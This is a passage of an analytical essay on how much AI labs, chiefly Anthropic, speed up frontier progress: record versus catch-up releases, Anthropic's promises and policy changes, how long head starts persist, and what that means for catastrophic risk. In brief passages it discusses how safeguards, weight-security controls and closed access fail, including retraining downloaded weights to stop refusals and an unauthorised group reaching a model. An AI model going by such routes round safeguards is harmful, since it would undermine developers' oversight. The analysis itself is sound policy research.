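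The same arithmetic works for a lab's steady output as well as for a single discovery. Suppose that Anthropic supplies a tenth of the whole industry's improvement in methods, measured in logarithms, and that no other lab would have made up for its absence. If methods improve 3x a year, effective compute would grow by a factor of 5 × 3^0.9 a year without Anthropic instead of 15, so the industry would need about 12.5 months to make a year's progress. Each year of Anthropic's work would then advance the frontier by about 15 days, or by about 23 days if methods improve 10x a year. With a one-third share, the advance at the 3x rate would be nearly two months. These figures would be lower if rivals would soon have found some of the same methods. Estimating Anthropic's share would require knowing which of its rivals' methods came from Anthropic, and the companies don't publish that.

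## Does a release that sets a record carry a different risk from one that catches up?

The methods so far mostly credit the lab that reaches a capability first, so DeepSeek-R1 counts for zero in the deletion exercise. That does not mean a company does no harm if it only catches up. Anthropic's supporters and critics have argued for years about whether it promised to go no further than catching up.

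A frontier-pushing release exceeds every earlier model on the chosen measure, while a gap-closing release brings its developer nearer to the frontier without passing it.

### The same model can be both

Whether Claude 3 Opus set a record or caught up when Anthropic announced it in March 2024 depends on the comparison. According to DailyAI's *Anthropic releases Claude 3 which beats GPT-4 in benchmarks* (2024), Anthropic was the first company to claim a win over GPT-4 across a wide range of tests, after others had described their models as "approaching" or "nearly" matching it. But Anthropic's table mostly used the original GPT-4, which was a year old. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that engineers had got higher scores from the newer GPT-4 Turbo by refining their prompts, and a reader who collected the published results found GPT-4 Turbo ahead on every test that both models had taken.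 On the ECI, Opus beat every earlier model, though by only 0.3 points.

Whether a release sets a record can also depend on the date of the comparison. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers, voters at first preferred GPT-4 Turbo to Opus, but by the end of March Opus had a narrow lead.

The definition also leaves out price. R1 scored three points below OpenAI's o1, but DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens and OpenAI charged $60. R1 would set a record on a plot of the best capability available for a dollar.

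| Release | Record by this comparison | Catch-up by this one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | ECI, by 0.3 points | GPT-4 Turbo with refined prompts |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Price, and models anyone can download | ECI, three points below o1 |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Coding, by Anthropic's account | ECI, where OpenAI's o3 led |
| GPT-5.5 and its Pro version, April 2026 | ECI, among models in Epoch's table | Hacking, behind Claude Mythos Preview |

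For risk, the useful comparison is on the dangerous skill itself, among models that the people who might misuse it can actually get.

### What each kind of release changes

A release that sets a record gives rivals evidence that an approach works, as o1 did for reasoning models, and raises the score they have to beat. A rival with a nearly finished model below that score can sell it cheaply or keep training it. A release that only matches a model already on sale gives rivals less reason to change their plans.

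A release that sets a record can also give people outside the company a dangerous skill for the first time. Mythos Preview, for example, was the first model to finish AISI's simulated network attack. In early April 2026, an attacker could get that level of skill only from Anthropic, so the danger depended on whom Anthropic gave access to and how closely it monitored them.

A release that matches another company's record can still add risk if the first company's safeguards work. Suppose they stop a determined attacker 90% of the time. If a second company offers an equal model with equally good safeguards that fail independently, the chance that at least one company lets the attacker through rises from 10% to 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. The catch-up release adds 9 percentage points of risk, nearly as much as the 10 added by the record. If the second company's safeguards stop only half of such attempts,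 the chance rises to 55%, and the catch-up release adds four and a half times as much risk as the record did. It adds less if the same trick gets past both companies' safeguards, and nothing if the attacker would have succeeded anyway.

A release that catches up also reduces how long the leader can afford to delay. A lab that is four months ahead can spend up to four months on extra testing, or on a pause, without losing its lead. If a rival's release cuts that lead to one month, the leader can spend only one month, even though the frontier hasn't moved. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent seven months testing and adjusting it before release. Nobody outside the company knows how much of that time it would have cut if a strong rival had been close behind.

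When Claude 3 came out, some critics feared that it would lead OpenAI to skimp on safety tests for GPT-5, and that this would set a precedent for later models. GPT-5 came out 17 months later, in August 2025, so its release date shows no sign of such pressure. The pressure could still have affected the testing of the models in between.

Catch-up releases also intensify ordinary commercial competition. When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, Fortune (2024) observed that AI companies struggled to make their products stand out for more than a few weeks. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, replied that models do differ in features, availability and specialisation. But companies that can't stay ahead on quality have more reason to compete on price and on how often they release something new. Claude 3.5 Sonnet set a record at a fifth of the price of Claude 3 Opus.

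### DeepSeek-R1

R1 is the hardest case for the view that catching up is harmless. It set no capability record, yet it affected markets and governments more than o1 had. On 27 January 2025, a week after the release and just after DeepSeek's app had topped Apple's American download chart, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17%. The company lost nearly $600 billion in value, at that time the largest one-day loss in stock market history.

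Investors feared that AI companies would need fewer chips if a good reasoning model was so cheap to build, but the companies buying the chips evidently disagreed. In the first week of February, Alphabet announced about $75 billion of capital spending for 2025 and Amazon about $100 billion, both well above their 2024 spending. R1's release doesn't explain these increases, since the companies had probably settled most of their plans before it, but they went ahead with the increases despite the panic.

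After DeepSeek released R1, Sam Altman called the new competitor invigorating and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", an unusually direct admission that a follower had made a leader hurry. R1 had at most a small effect on the timing of OpenAI's next model, o3-mini. It came out on 31 January 2025, and Altman had already said in December that it would be released around the end of January. Other changes are easier to connect to R1. OpenAI gave free users a reasoning model for the first time, and a week later it began to show users more of the model's reasoning, which DeepSeek had displayed from the start. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two language models, the first it had released openly since GPT-2 in 2019.

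Donald Trump called DeepSeek's app a "wake-up call" for American industry. Italy's data protection authority blocked the app within days, Australia banned it from government devices, and South Korea suspended new downloads. In the United States, Dario Amodei, in an essay that month, and others cited R1 as a reason to tighten limits on chip sales to China. In April the American government began to require a licence for exports of Nvidia's H20 chip, but it had been tightening these rules since 2022 and might have done so anyway. In China, Xi Jinping invited DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a meeting with business leaders in February. Chinese officials were already interested in DeepSeek before the panic, since China's premier had met Liang on the day R1 came out.

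Most of these reactions had to do with R1's low price, its Chinese origin and its popularity as an app. An index of capability measures none of these, so a zero in the deletion exercise doesn't mean a release had no effect on the race. The evidence that R1 moved the frontier itself is much weaker. Altman promised earlier releases, but that doesn't necessarily mean faster research.

### Closed models and public weights

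In February 2025, a month after R1, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also came close to o1. Both were catch-up releases, but Anthropic kept Claude's weights private, so it can refuse a customer, block a type of request, repair a safeguard that users have learned to evade, or withdraw the model. DeepSeek can do none of this with a copy of R1 that someone has already downloaded, and the owner of that copy can retrain it to stop refusing requests.

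Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes how the company protects its strongest models. Programs called classifiers screen requests and answers for dangerous content while people use the model. A second employee has to approve any request for access to the weights, and limits on outgoing data slow any attempt to copy them out. All of these measures depend on Anthropic holding the only copy of the weights. The company also says it doesn't aim to stop state-sponsored attackers who target it specifically, or sophisticated insiders.

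Closed models can leak in other ways. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, an unauthorised group got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, through a contractor's access to an outside vendor's systems. Still, a company can cut off such access once it finds out, which is impossible with published weights.

In the attacker example, a model with public weights and no lasting safeguards raises the chance of success to 100%, however careful the earlier companies were. So a catch-up release can be the most dangerous release at a given level of capability without advancing the frontier. A closed lab's safeguards therefore protect the public only until open models catch up, which currently takes about four months on the ECI. However, public weights also let defenders and independent researchers study a strong model without asking a company's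 permission.

### When rivals are only weeks behind

A record has little direct effect if others would have reached the same level within weeks. But the releasing lab can rely on this only if it knows how close its rivals are, and it can be wrong, as OpenAI's staff reportedly were about o1.

The argument also fails if every lab follows it. The ECI record rose from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 in steps that averaged about two points, or less than two months of progress at the recent rate, so each lab could truthfully have said that its own step was small. If every lab had refused to release anything better than the best public model, the public record would have stayed at GPT-4.

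A lead of a few weeks can also matter a great deal when a skill is useful for both attack and defence. Anthropic's partners could use Mythos Preview to fix their own software before attackers had a comparable tool. If a less careful company had reached that level first and sold the model to everyone, defenders would have had no head start. A careful lab therefore has a reason to set such a record itself, as long as it controls the first release and doesn't help its rivals get there sooner.

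### What Anthropic wrote and what people say it promised

In its March 2023 essay on AI safety, Anthropic wrote that it generally didn't publish capabilities research, because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also said it aimed to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities. Neither statement is a promise never to release the best model. Anthropic did commit to developing models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards.

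Anthropic's September 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) required the company to judge a model's danger against a world without other advanced AI systems. Anthropic therefore could not justify releasing a dangerous model because a rival had already released one. The policy made no exception for models that only caught up with rivals, and it allowed models that set records as long as the safeguards were adequate.

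A model could also set a record without the policy requiring full testing. Anthropic had to run its full set of dangerous-capability tests when a model's effective compute had grown fourfold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet set an ECI record but stayed below that threshold, although it solved 64% of the problems on Anthropic's internal coding test, compared with 38% for Claude 3 Opus.

People who spoke to Dario Amodei reported the stronger promise. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, understood that the company had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The writer Gwern Branwen gathered from a long conversation with Amodei in October 2022 that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but release only second-best ones, and wait for someone else to move first. One of the company's critics reports that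 Nishad Singh, a former executive at FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that also invested early in Anthropic, came away with the same impression.

Amodei was milder on a 2022 podcast, where he argued that Anthropic shouldn't race ahead, build much bigger models than other organisations or stoke excitement, and that it should do its safety work on models reasonably close to the state of the art.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, said that before he joined he never had the impression that the company wouldn't advance the state of the art. In April 2023 TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had predicted in a pitch to investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Branwen saw no contradiction, since a company can be far ahead in private and still release only its second-best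 model. Others thought that investors were unlikely to invest billions on those terms.

The argument began when Claude 3 appeared. Critics said that Anthropic had misled people, either by overstating how good Opus was or by breaking its word. Defenders answered that Claude 3 roughly matched a year-old OpenAI model, so releasing it was consistent with staying behind the frontier. When asked later, Anthropic said that it had no policy against releasing models well beyond the state of the art, and that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond it.

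Several people separately remember the same assurance, which is fairly good evidence that Amodei said something close to it. But no one has produced a written version, and some employees have since described it as an informal priority of that period. Opus's lead on the ECI equalled about two and a half weeks of progress, which many people would not call a meaningful advance. Raymond Arnold thinks the exact wording matters less than the effect. He lists explanations ranging from a misunderstanding to a lie, and argues that even an accidental one is serious when a company is raising huge sums to build a dangerous technology.

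By 2025 Anthropic no longer sounded like a company that wanted to stay behind. When it launched Claude 4 that May, it wrote that the models were "setting new standards" and called Opus 4 the world's best coding model. In 2026 Mythos Preview set records in hacking and Fable 5 took the lead on the ECI.

Anthropic also rewrote its policy in February 2026, removing the commitment that could by itself have stopped a release. According to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This is the clearest case on record of competition reducing a lab's freedom to hold back, and the evidence is the lab's own explanation. The change also reverses part of the 2023 position, in which a rival's conduct was no excuse.

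In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that slowing AI development to gain time would "likely be a good thing", according to a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations. But according to Tech Trenches, the company would pause only if competitors at the frontier verifiably did the same.

Anthropic's latest decision is closer to what Branwen remembers. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company has an internal model that appears more powerful than Mythos and doesn't plan to release it. Anthropic is not slowing development broadly, and it has raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) suggests that Model 2 might be specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to accelerate other companies. Only the last reason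 would be the old concern about racing. Anthropic could still use the unreleased model to build the next one.

### The argument for being at the frontier

In a 2023 essay, Anthropic argues that safety researchers need the strongest models. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods, such as having models debate each other, work only with large models. Researchers also need to see how safety properties change with scale, and if large models turn out to be very dangerous, someone has to produce the evidence. Anthropic concedes that this creates a difficult trade-off, because safety research could speed up the arrival of dangerous systems.

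These are reasons for a lab to have a strong model in-house, but it wouldn't need to sell the model or have the best one. A lab a few months behind could do most of the same research.

The case for competing openly rests more on influence. Michael Gerstenhaber, a product lead at Anthropic, told Fortune (2025) that the company was in a "race to the top" and was "putting pressure on all the labs to increase that in a safe way". Anthropic's February 2026 report has sections on making risk-reducing practices practical and on informing the world about AI. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published safety frameworks within eight months of Anthropic's RSP, which is some evidence of this influence, though governments and outside researchers were asking for such policies at the same time.

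In *Anthropic*, his notes on the 2023 essay, Matuschak finds the argument unpersuasive because the essay doesn't discuss incentives. Founders, funders and employees all stand to gain from going faster, and he thinks a claim that they will resist doing so needs a long justification. He also finds no explanation of why other labs would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. Gerstenhaber's remark raises a related problem, since a rival under pressure from a better Claude may improve its models without improving its safeguards.

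Critics also doubt that Anthropic would recognise the moment to stop. In the 2023 essay, Anthropic says that if safety proves nearly impossible, its role is to sound the alarm, and that it should act as though this might be the case until it has good evidence otherwise. The critics have found no stated test for deciding whether it is the case. In July 2025 Amodei said he saw "absolutely no evidence" that people would be unable to control the technology.

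Kaplan's explanation is awkward for the influence argument. If Anthropic had to drop its unilateral commitment because its rivals were racing ahead, then two and a half years of setting an example hadn't persuaded them to accept the same constraint. Anthropic can reply that its rivals would have been more reckless without it, and that it could warn governments about automated hacking in 2026 because its own model was the first to have that capability.

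## Does an earlier release today bring dangerous systems forward by as much?

Nearly all the estimates so far measure an advance at the level of capability a lab had just reached. People who worry about catastrophe care about a much higher level, and few estimates ask how much of the advance is left when the industry gets there. The share that is left is the persistence of the advance:

persistence = advance at the dangerous level ÷ advance today

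If a lab moved today's frontier forward by four months, and a dangerous system arrives one month earlier as a result, persistence is 25%. Nobody can measure persistence yet because the dangerous system doesn't exist, but a simple model of what drives progress implies a value for it. Most people who argue about AI timelines hold such a model without writing it down.

### If chips set the pace

Suppose capability depends only on something the release doesn't affect, such as the world's supply of chips:

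capability at date t = f(chips available at date t)

A dangerous capability then arrives when the supply reaches the amount it requires, say in June 2029. If a lab releases this year's best model in March instead of June, the world gets that model three months earlier. The chip factories don't run any faster as a result, so the dangerous system still arrives in June 2029, and persistence is zero.

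Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe an extreme case of this kind:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the efficiency of a lab's methods and T is its training compute. If A is 100 and T is 10, capability is 100, and doubling A doesn't increase it, because the lab lacks the compute to use better methods and has to wait for more chips. They don't claim that the world works like this, but there is some evidence that methods help more at larger scale, and compute explains most of the difference in performance between models at the frontier.

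### If each advance builds on the last

Now suppose the speed of progress depends only on the level the field has already reached, because better models and methods help researchers find the next ones:

speed of progress = g(level)

Each small step up then takes a time equal to its size divided by the speed at that level. Adding up the steps gives the time from one level to another:

time from C₀ to c = ∫ dC ÷ g(C), from C₀ to c

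This expression doesn't depend on the calendar date. Progress from C₀ to c takes the same time whenever it starts, so a lab that gets the field to C₀ two months early also gets it to c two months early. Persistence is therefore 100% for any g.

In particular, it holds when progress accelerates. Suppose the first doubling of capability takes eight months, and the next three take four months, two months and one month:

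| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 4 | Level 8 | Level 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the early release | March 2027 | November 2027 | March 2028 | May 2028 | June 2028 |
| With the early release | January 2027 | September 2027 | January 2028 | March 2028 | April 2028 |

The early course is two months ahead in every column, so the dangerous system comes only two months sooner. Its capability is 19% higher in March 2027 and nearly three times as high by April 2028 (16 against 5.7). Someone comparing capability on each date would therefore wrongly conclude that a small push had grown enormously.

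### If both matter

Real research needs people and chips as well as good models, so a more realistic equation multiplies the two influences:

speed of progress = h(date) × g(level)

Here h is the contribution of researchers and chips that would have been there anyway. The climb from today's level to a dangerous one now takes a fixed amount of this outside effort, because the help that AI gives at each level is the same whenever the field gets there. A lab that puts the field N months ahead has saved it N months of effort at today's rate. If outside effort is three times as large when the dangerous system is near, the field could have made up that amount in a third of the time. So, for small pushes,

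persistence = h(today) ÷ h(when the dangerous level arrives)

If outside effort doubles every year, a two-month head start shrinks to one month after a year and half a month after two. An earlier release does give developers AI assistants sooner, but they have fewer chips and researchers at that point than they would have had if they had reached the same capability level later.

Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of how fast these inputs grow. Staff numbers at the leading labs rose two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. They put growth in total research effort at threefold a year. They don't estimate how much research speeds up when effort triples. Its speed might triple too, or rise by less if the extra researchers duplicate each other's work. The middle row of the table shows the result if speed rises with the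 square root of effort.

| Growth in research speed from outside inputs | Persistence after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.7x a year | 58% | 33% | 19% |
| 3x a year | 33% | 11% | 4% |

This would greatly reduce some of the estimates in the debate. Campos thought that Anthropic had brought ChatGPT and GPT-4 forward by 3 to 5 months. Three years later, three days to four weeks of that would remain, provided the early releases didn't also change how many people and chips the field had. The reduction is much smaller for an advance made shortly before dangerous systems arrive, so a month gained by Anthropic now probably matters more than a month gained in 2022.

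An advance can also grow if outside effort falls. If a chip shortage or a new law halved the speed of research from a fixed date, a month's head start gained before that date would take two months to make up afterwards. Slower growth in chips isn't enough to make an advance grow, though it does make persistence fall more slowly.

### Does a small push compound?

The best-known statement of the opposite view is *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture. It responds to Christiano's argument that RLHF did little harm because others would soon have developed it. Conjecture replied that, even so, taking small steps slightly earlier can have large effects later, because progress looks exponential until a line of research runs out. Its hypothetical graph shows a slight early increase leading to the first lethal system arriving much sooner.

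Several readers objected in the comments on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. One of them, who has worked on AI safety at DeepMind, pointed out that the "small" increase in the graph equalled the progress everyone else would make in a third to a half of the time left before catastrophe. He added that if capability grows exponentially, compounding can be ignored, and the dangerous system comes sooner by the time the rest of the field would have taken to make the same progress, so only that time needs to be estimated.

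Effective compute gives a simple check. Suppose it grows 15-fold a year, and one lab's discovery raises it by 5% for good. By the conversion formula for multipliers, that is worth 365 × ln(1.05) ÷ ln(15), or 6.6 days. If we set today's effective compute at 1, the results are:

| | Today | After 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the discovery | 1 | 15 | 3,375 |
| With it | 1.05 | 15.75 | 3,544 |
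| Extra effective compute | 0.05 | 0.75 | 169 |
| Time gained | 6.6 days | 6.6 days | 6.6 days |

The extra compute grows more than three-thousandfold, but the time gained stays the same because the field is also advancing faster by then.

Conjecture replied that the graph was only meant to remind people that effects compound. In its example, a discovery that brings in $2 billion of investment now, growing at 20% a year, adds much more than $2 billion ten years later. The addition would then be about $12.4 billion. But if total investment starts at $200 billion and grows at the same rate, the addition is 1% of the total, or 20 days of growth, at both dates.

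One commenter who agreed about exponentials thought that compounding might still occur if growth were hyperbolic, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the last. The derivation above rules out compounding whenever the speed of progress depends only on the current level of capability. Hyperbolic growth does partly support Conjecture in another way, because the same discovery saves more months if it comes early, although those months don't multiply afterwards. In the example with shrinking doublings, a discovery that doubles capability saves eight months at the start and one month at the end.

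The same reasoning applies to Campos's claim that N months is a lower bound because earlier AI helps to build the next AI. It does help, but without the early release, developers would get the same help when they reached the same level of capability. The advance grows only if the field has more people and chips at a given level than it would otherwise have had there. If these inputs grow threefold a year, reaching a level one month early means reaching it with 9% fewer of them. To keep the whole month, the early release has to attract about 10% more people and chips than there would have been on that date. Keeping a three-month advance requires 32% more, and keeping a five-month advance requires 58% more. Larger increases would make the advance grow. Christiano and Habryka put ChatGPT's effect on total AI investment at 2 to 5%. Multiplying that by five, Habryka's largest weight, gives at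 most 25%, which is less than a three-month advance requires.

### The best case for compounding

An earlier release brings more distant systems forward by more if it permanently raises the growth rate of effective compute, and not just its level. Suppose a release increases investment enough that training compute grows 5.3-fold a year instead of fivefold, so effective compute grows 16-fold a year instead of 15-fold. A system that was one year away then arrives a little over eight days sooner, and one that was three years away arrives 25 days sooner. Campos and Conjecture expect this pattern.

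The AI Futures Project finds that the leading AI company's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about 17% a point. If revenue depends only on capability, then so do the chips that companies can buy, which pushes persistence back towards 100% but not above it. Persistence can exceed 100% only if a release makes companies spend more at a given level of capability than they otherwise would, for example because they fear a rival. This is how an extra lab speeds up the takeoff in Gan's model of racing labs.

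Extra investment also takes time to increase the supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite The Economist's count of at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. If power and permits limit construction, part of a surge in investment raises prices rather than adding chips.

A new lab can also lead to the founding of others. Anthropic's success may have shown investors that a start-up can compete with OpenAI, which may have made it easier for another founder to raise money. If each new lab leads on average to half a further lab, the total effect is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or twice the effect of the original. If each leads to a tenth of a further lab, the effect rises by only 11%. Nobody has estimated this fraction for AI, but it would need to be large to change the answer much.

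Conjecture also argues that small pushes add up, so the total might matter even if every safety researcher considers his own contribution negligible. This is right, and Christiano's own figures illustrate it. If each of the hundred people who did most sped up progress by 0.3%, roughly his guess for himself, their contributions would sum to 30%, or more than a year over his four years at OpenAI. The true total is smaller because the contributions overlap, but small pushes can add up this way without compounding. The argument matters more for judging what a whole community should do than for judging a single release.

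### The overhang argument

Christiano has argued that speeding up AI today brings later systems forward by a smaller amount, because slowing progress today leads to faster progress afterwards. Slower progress leaves an overhang, which is the gap between what existing chips and models could do and what people have so far got them to do. If nobody had released ChatGPT, people would have gone on underestimating language models while chips got better and more researchers trained in the field. Once they noticed, progress would have been faster and more abrupt. Likewise, a company that holds back on spending can scale up quickly later, and Christiano would rather see the first transformative systems come from $10 billion training runs than from $1 billion ones.

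He guessed that making AI look better by a year brings powerful AI forward by about half a year. Growth in investment, chips, trained staff and products would also speed up in response, but by less than a year, since all of them take time. The equation gives a persistence of 50% when research speed from outside inputs has doubled by the time the dangerous system arrives. At the growth rates in the table, that doubling takes between eight and fifteen months, so his guess looks high for a system several years away, unless the push also attracts a lot of money.

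He also thought that how long a speedup lasts depends on the kind of progress. RLHF and chain of thought are fairly obvious ideas that don't take long to put into practice, so a field that missed them would catch up quickly. An early release based on such an idea should have little lasting effect on later progress.

Conjecture objected that closing an overhang means discovering capabilities faster. For a few years, only a small circle of people around the game AI Dungeon knew about chain-of-thought prompting. Once it became public, labs trained their models to do it, and capabilities rose significantly. Conjecture concluded that the years of obscurity had slowed progress drastically, and warned that nobody can tell in advance which capabilities are safe to bring out of a given model.

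The objection is correct, but Christiano had already accepted that closing an overhang speeds up progress now. He claimed that slower progress later would offset the speedup. The AI Dungeon case would count against this claim if labs had failed to catch up after chain of thought became known, but Conjecture gives no evidence of such a failure. The case is at least as good an example of a delay that the field made up quickly.

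A commenter who leaned towards Conjecture's side gave a more careful version. Closing an overhang early does no lasting harm only if somebody would almost certainly have closed it anyway and closing it early has no other effects. In particular, the demonstration mustn't lead investors to spend sooner, and researchers mustn't learn anything from having the better system for longer. Both conditions clearly fail to some degree for ChatGPT, so a persistence of zero is as implausible for it as one above 100%.

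The historical evidence is thin. If overhangs were important, progress should tend to slow after an unusually large advance. Researchers at AI Impacts, a project that studies the history and future of AI, looked for this in data on AI and other technologies. They found that large advances had no apparent effect on the later rate of progress, which favours full persistence. But they described the work as very preliminary, with a small dataset and no rigorous statistics, and never published it.

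Conjecture also disagreed with Christiano on a point that these equations can't represent. It thinks the field settled on large general-purpose language models partly by accident, when GPT-2 and GPT-3 made scaling famous, and could have taken a safer path. If so, GPT-3's main effect was to move the field onto a different curve, and estimating how many months it moved the field along one curve misses most of that effect.

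### How strongly does AI speed up AI research now?

Whether progress feeds on itself has become easier to study since 2023, because labs now use their own models for much of their research. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would be strong enough to keep accelerating with no growth in people or chips. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

(return to research) × (gain in research effort per unit of capability) × (gain in capability per unit of efficiency) > 1

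The return to research is how much efficiency improves when research effort grows. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives the usual definition, in which the return is 1 if doubling effort doubles efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a return of about 1, because effort and efficiency have both recently tripled each year. For the last term they use 6.5, the number of ECI points a model gains when effective compute rises by a factor of e (about 2.7). The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra ECI point raises research effort by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

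They compare this with a survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI added little to engineers' productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which gives a loop about 60% as strong as it needs to be. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

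Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a best guess of 1.55x, in the sense that AI help is worth as much to the company as having every employee work 1.55 times as fast. Experiments also need chips, so the speed of research rises by less:

speed of research = (speed of staff)^0.55 × (compute for experiments)^0.45

This gives a research speedup of 1.27x. Redwood Research attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better methods and a third to larger training runs, so overall progress is about 18% faster than without AI help. The research gain averages about 1.5% per point over the same 16 points, so the loop has only a tenth of the required strength.

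We can use both figures to estimate how much of a single release's effect persists through this loop. Claude Fable 5 raised the record by 0.8 points for 86 days. If every leading lab's researchers had used it, then at 9% a point they would have done 7% more research over that period, or six extra days' worth. Methods are two-thirds of progress, so the later frontier would come forward by about four days, or by less than one day on Redwood Research's figures. So between 1% and 5% of those 86 days carries over, unless rivals also learned something from the release or spent more because of it. This is lower than the table's figures because a release only gives others a better tool for a while, whereas the table describes research that the field no longer has to do.

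But the loop is getting stronger. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that delegating work to AI is already speeding up the company's own development, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimates that the present speed-up for coding is 2x and expects the gain above 1x to double every five months, which would bring the speed-up to 3x in five months and 5x in ten. The project no longer assumes that present progress is what humans alone would have achieved.

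The evidence suggests that only part of a head start gained today would last until dangerous systems arrive. AI already helps research too much for chips alone to set the dates, but outside inputs such as chips and staff still grow too fast for the field's own capability level to be all that matters. The share that lasts depends mostly on how soon dangerous systems arrive. If AI strongly speeds up its own development, they would arrive sooner, leaving less time for chips and staff to grow, so more of the head start would survive. Even a self-sustaining acceleration wouldn't bring those systems forward by more than the original number of months.

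Two of the economists wrote in a note for METR that they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration, and that their calibration is a loose first draft. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that runaway growth is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest, and that the time each trip round the loop takes is pivotal. A better method helps to build the next one only after a lab has trained a model with it. When the AI Futures Project added this delay to its model, the predicted takeoff became somewhat slower.

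How much of an advance persists may also depend on the kind of capability. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to accelerate work whose results are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, than to accelerate everything at once. Hacking is probably in this group too, since an attack either works or fails. An advance in coding models today could therefore bring automated hacking forward by almost as much, but hardly bring forward skills that models can learn only from slow experience in the real world.

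## How do months gained turn into a change in catastrophic risk?

If part of an advance lasts until dangerous systems arrive, people have less time to make those systems safe. To turn the lost time into a change in the chance of catastrophe, we need the value of time, which is how much the risk would have fallen if everyone had had longer to prepare. It is easiest to state in percentage points per year:

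change in risk = advance × persistence × value of time

The inputs in this table are illustrative, and persistence is set at 100%:

| Advance | 1 point a year | 3 points a year | 10 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.02 points | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| One month | 0.08 points | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| Four months | 0.33 points | 1.0 | 3.3 |

If less of an advance persists, every entry shrinks in proportion. If a third of a four-month advance persists, it adds a third of a point to the risk at 3 points a year, instead of a whole point. At the same rate, the three days to four weeks that might remain of Campos's estimate for Anthropic would add 0.02 to 0.23 points.

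If the catastrophe killed everyone, 0.06 percentage points of risk would amount to nearly five million expected deaths. So a week isn't obviously too little to care about, although 0.06 points is a small part of a total risk that many people put at 10% or more.

### Which month does the world lose?

The formula treats all months as equally valuable, but Christiano's defence of his work at OpenAI relied on some months mattering more than others. He argued that bringing a ChatGPT-style awakening forward by a week did not do major harm, partly because people were doing so little to reduce AI risk in a typical week of 2018.

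His argument depends on what work would have been done in the lost week. If a lab brings GPT-4 and every later model forward by a month, researchers who need a model as good as GPT-4 still have the same amount of time with one before the first dangerous system. The month they lose is one in which they would have had only weaker models. Preparation that follows the calendar, such as training new safety researchers or negotiating a treaty, loses its last month instead. If safety work doubled every year whatever the models could do, the last month of a five-year wait would contain about 30 times as much work as the first. The same advance could therefore reduce preparation by very little or by a great deal.

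Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that safety work needs strong models. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, the months that Anthropic may have taken from the world in 2022 were a small loss for safety work, but any that it takes now are a large one.

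The first half of that conclusion is convenient for Anthropic, and the company's history is evidence against it. In 2022, Anthropic kept its first Claude for safety research, which only made sense if researchers could learn something from the models of the time. The value of time in 2022 was probably low but not zero.

The AI Futures Project also expects later months to be worth more. Its *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the danger of going too fast is greatest late in the takeoff, when smarter AI systems can also help with alignment and governance. It therefore criticises one of its own proposals, a fixed limit on the share of computing power that companies may spend on research, because the limit adds most of the extra time while AI is still fairly weak.

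### Governments and rivals

An earlier release reduces preparation less if governments react to what AI can visibly do, because they then react earlier too. Christiano thought that waking up to AI earlier might even be good for this reason. If governments work at the speed of elections and committee hearings, an earlier release does not lead to earlier laws.

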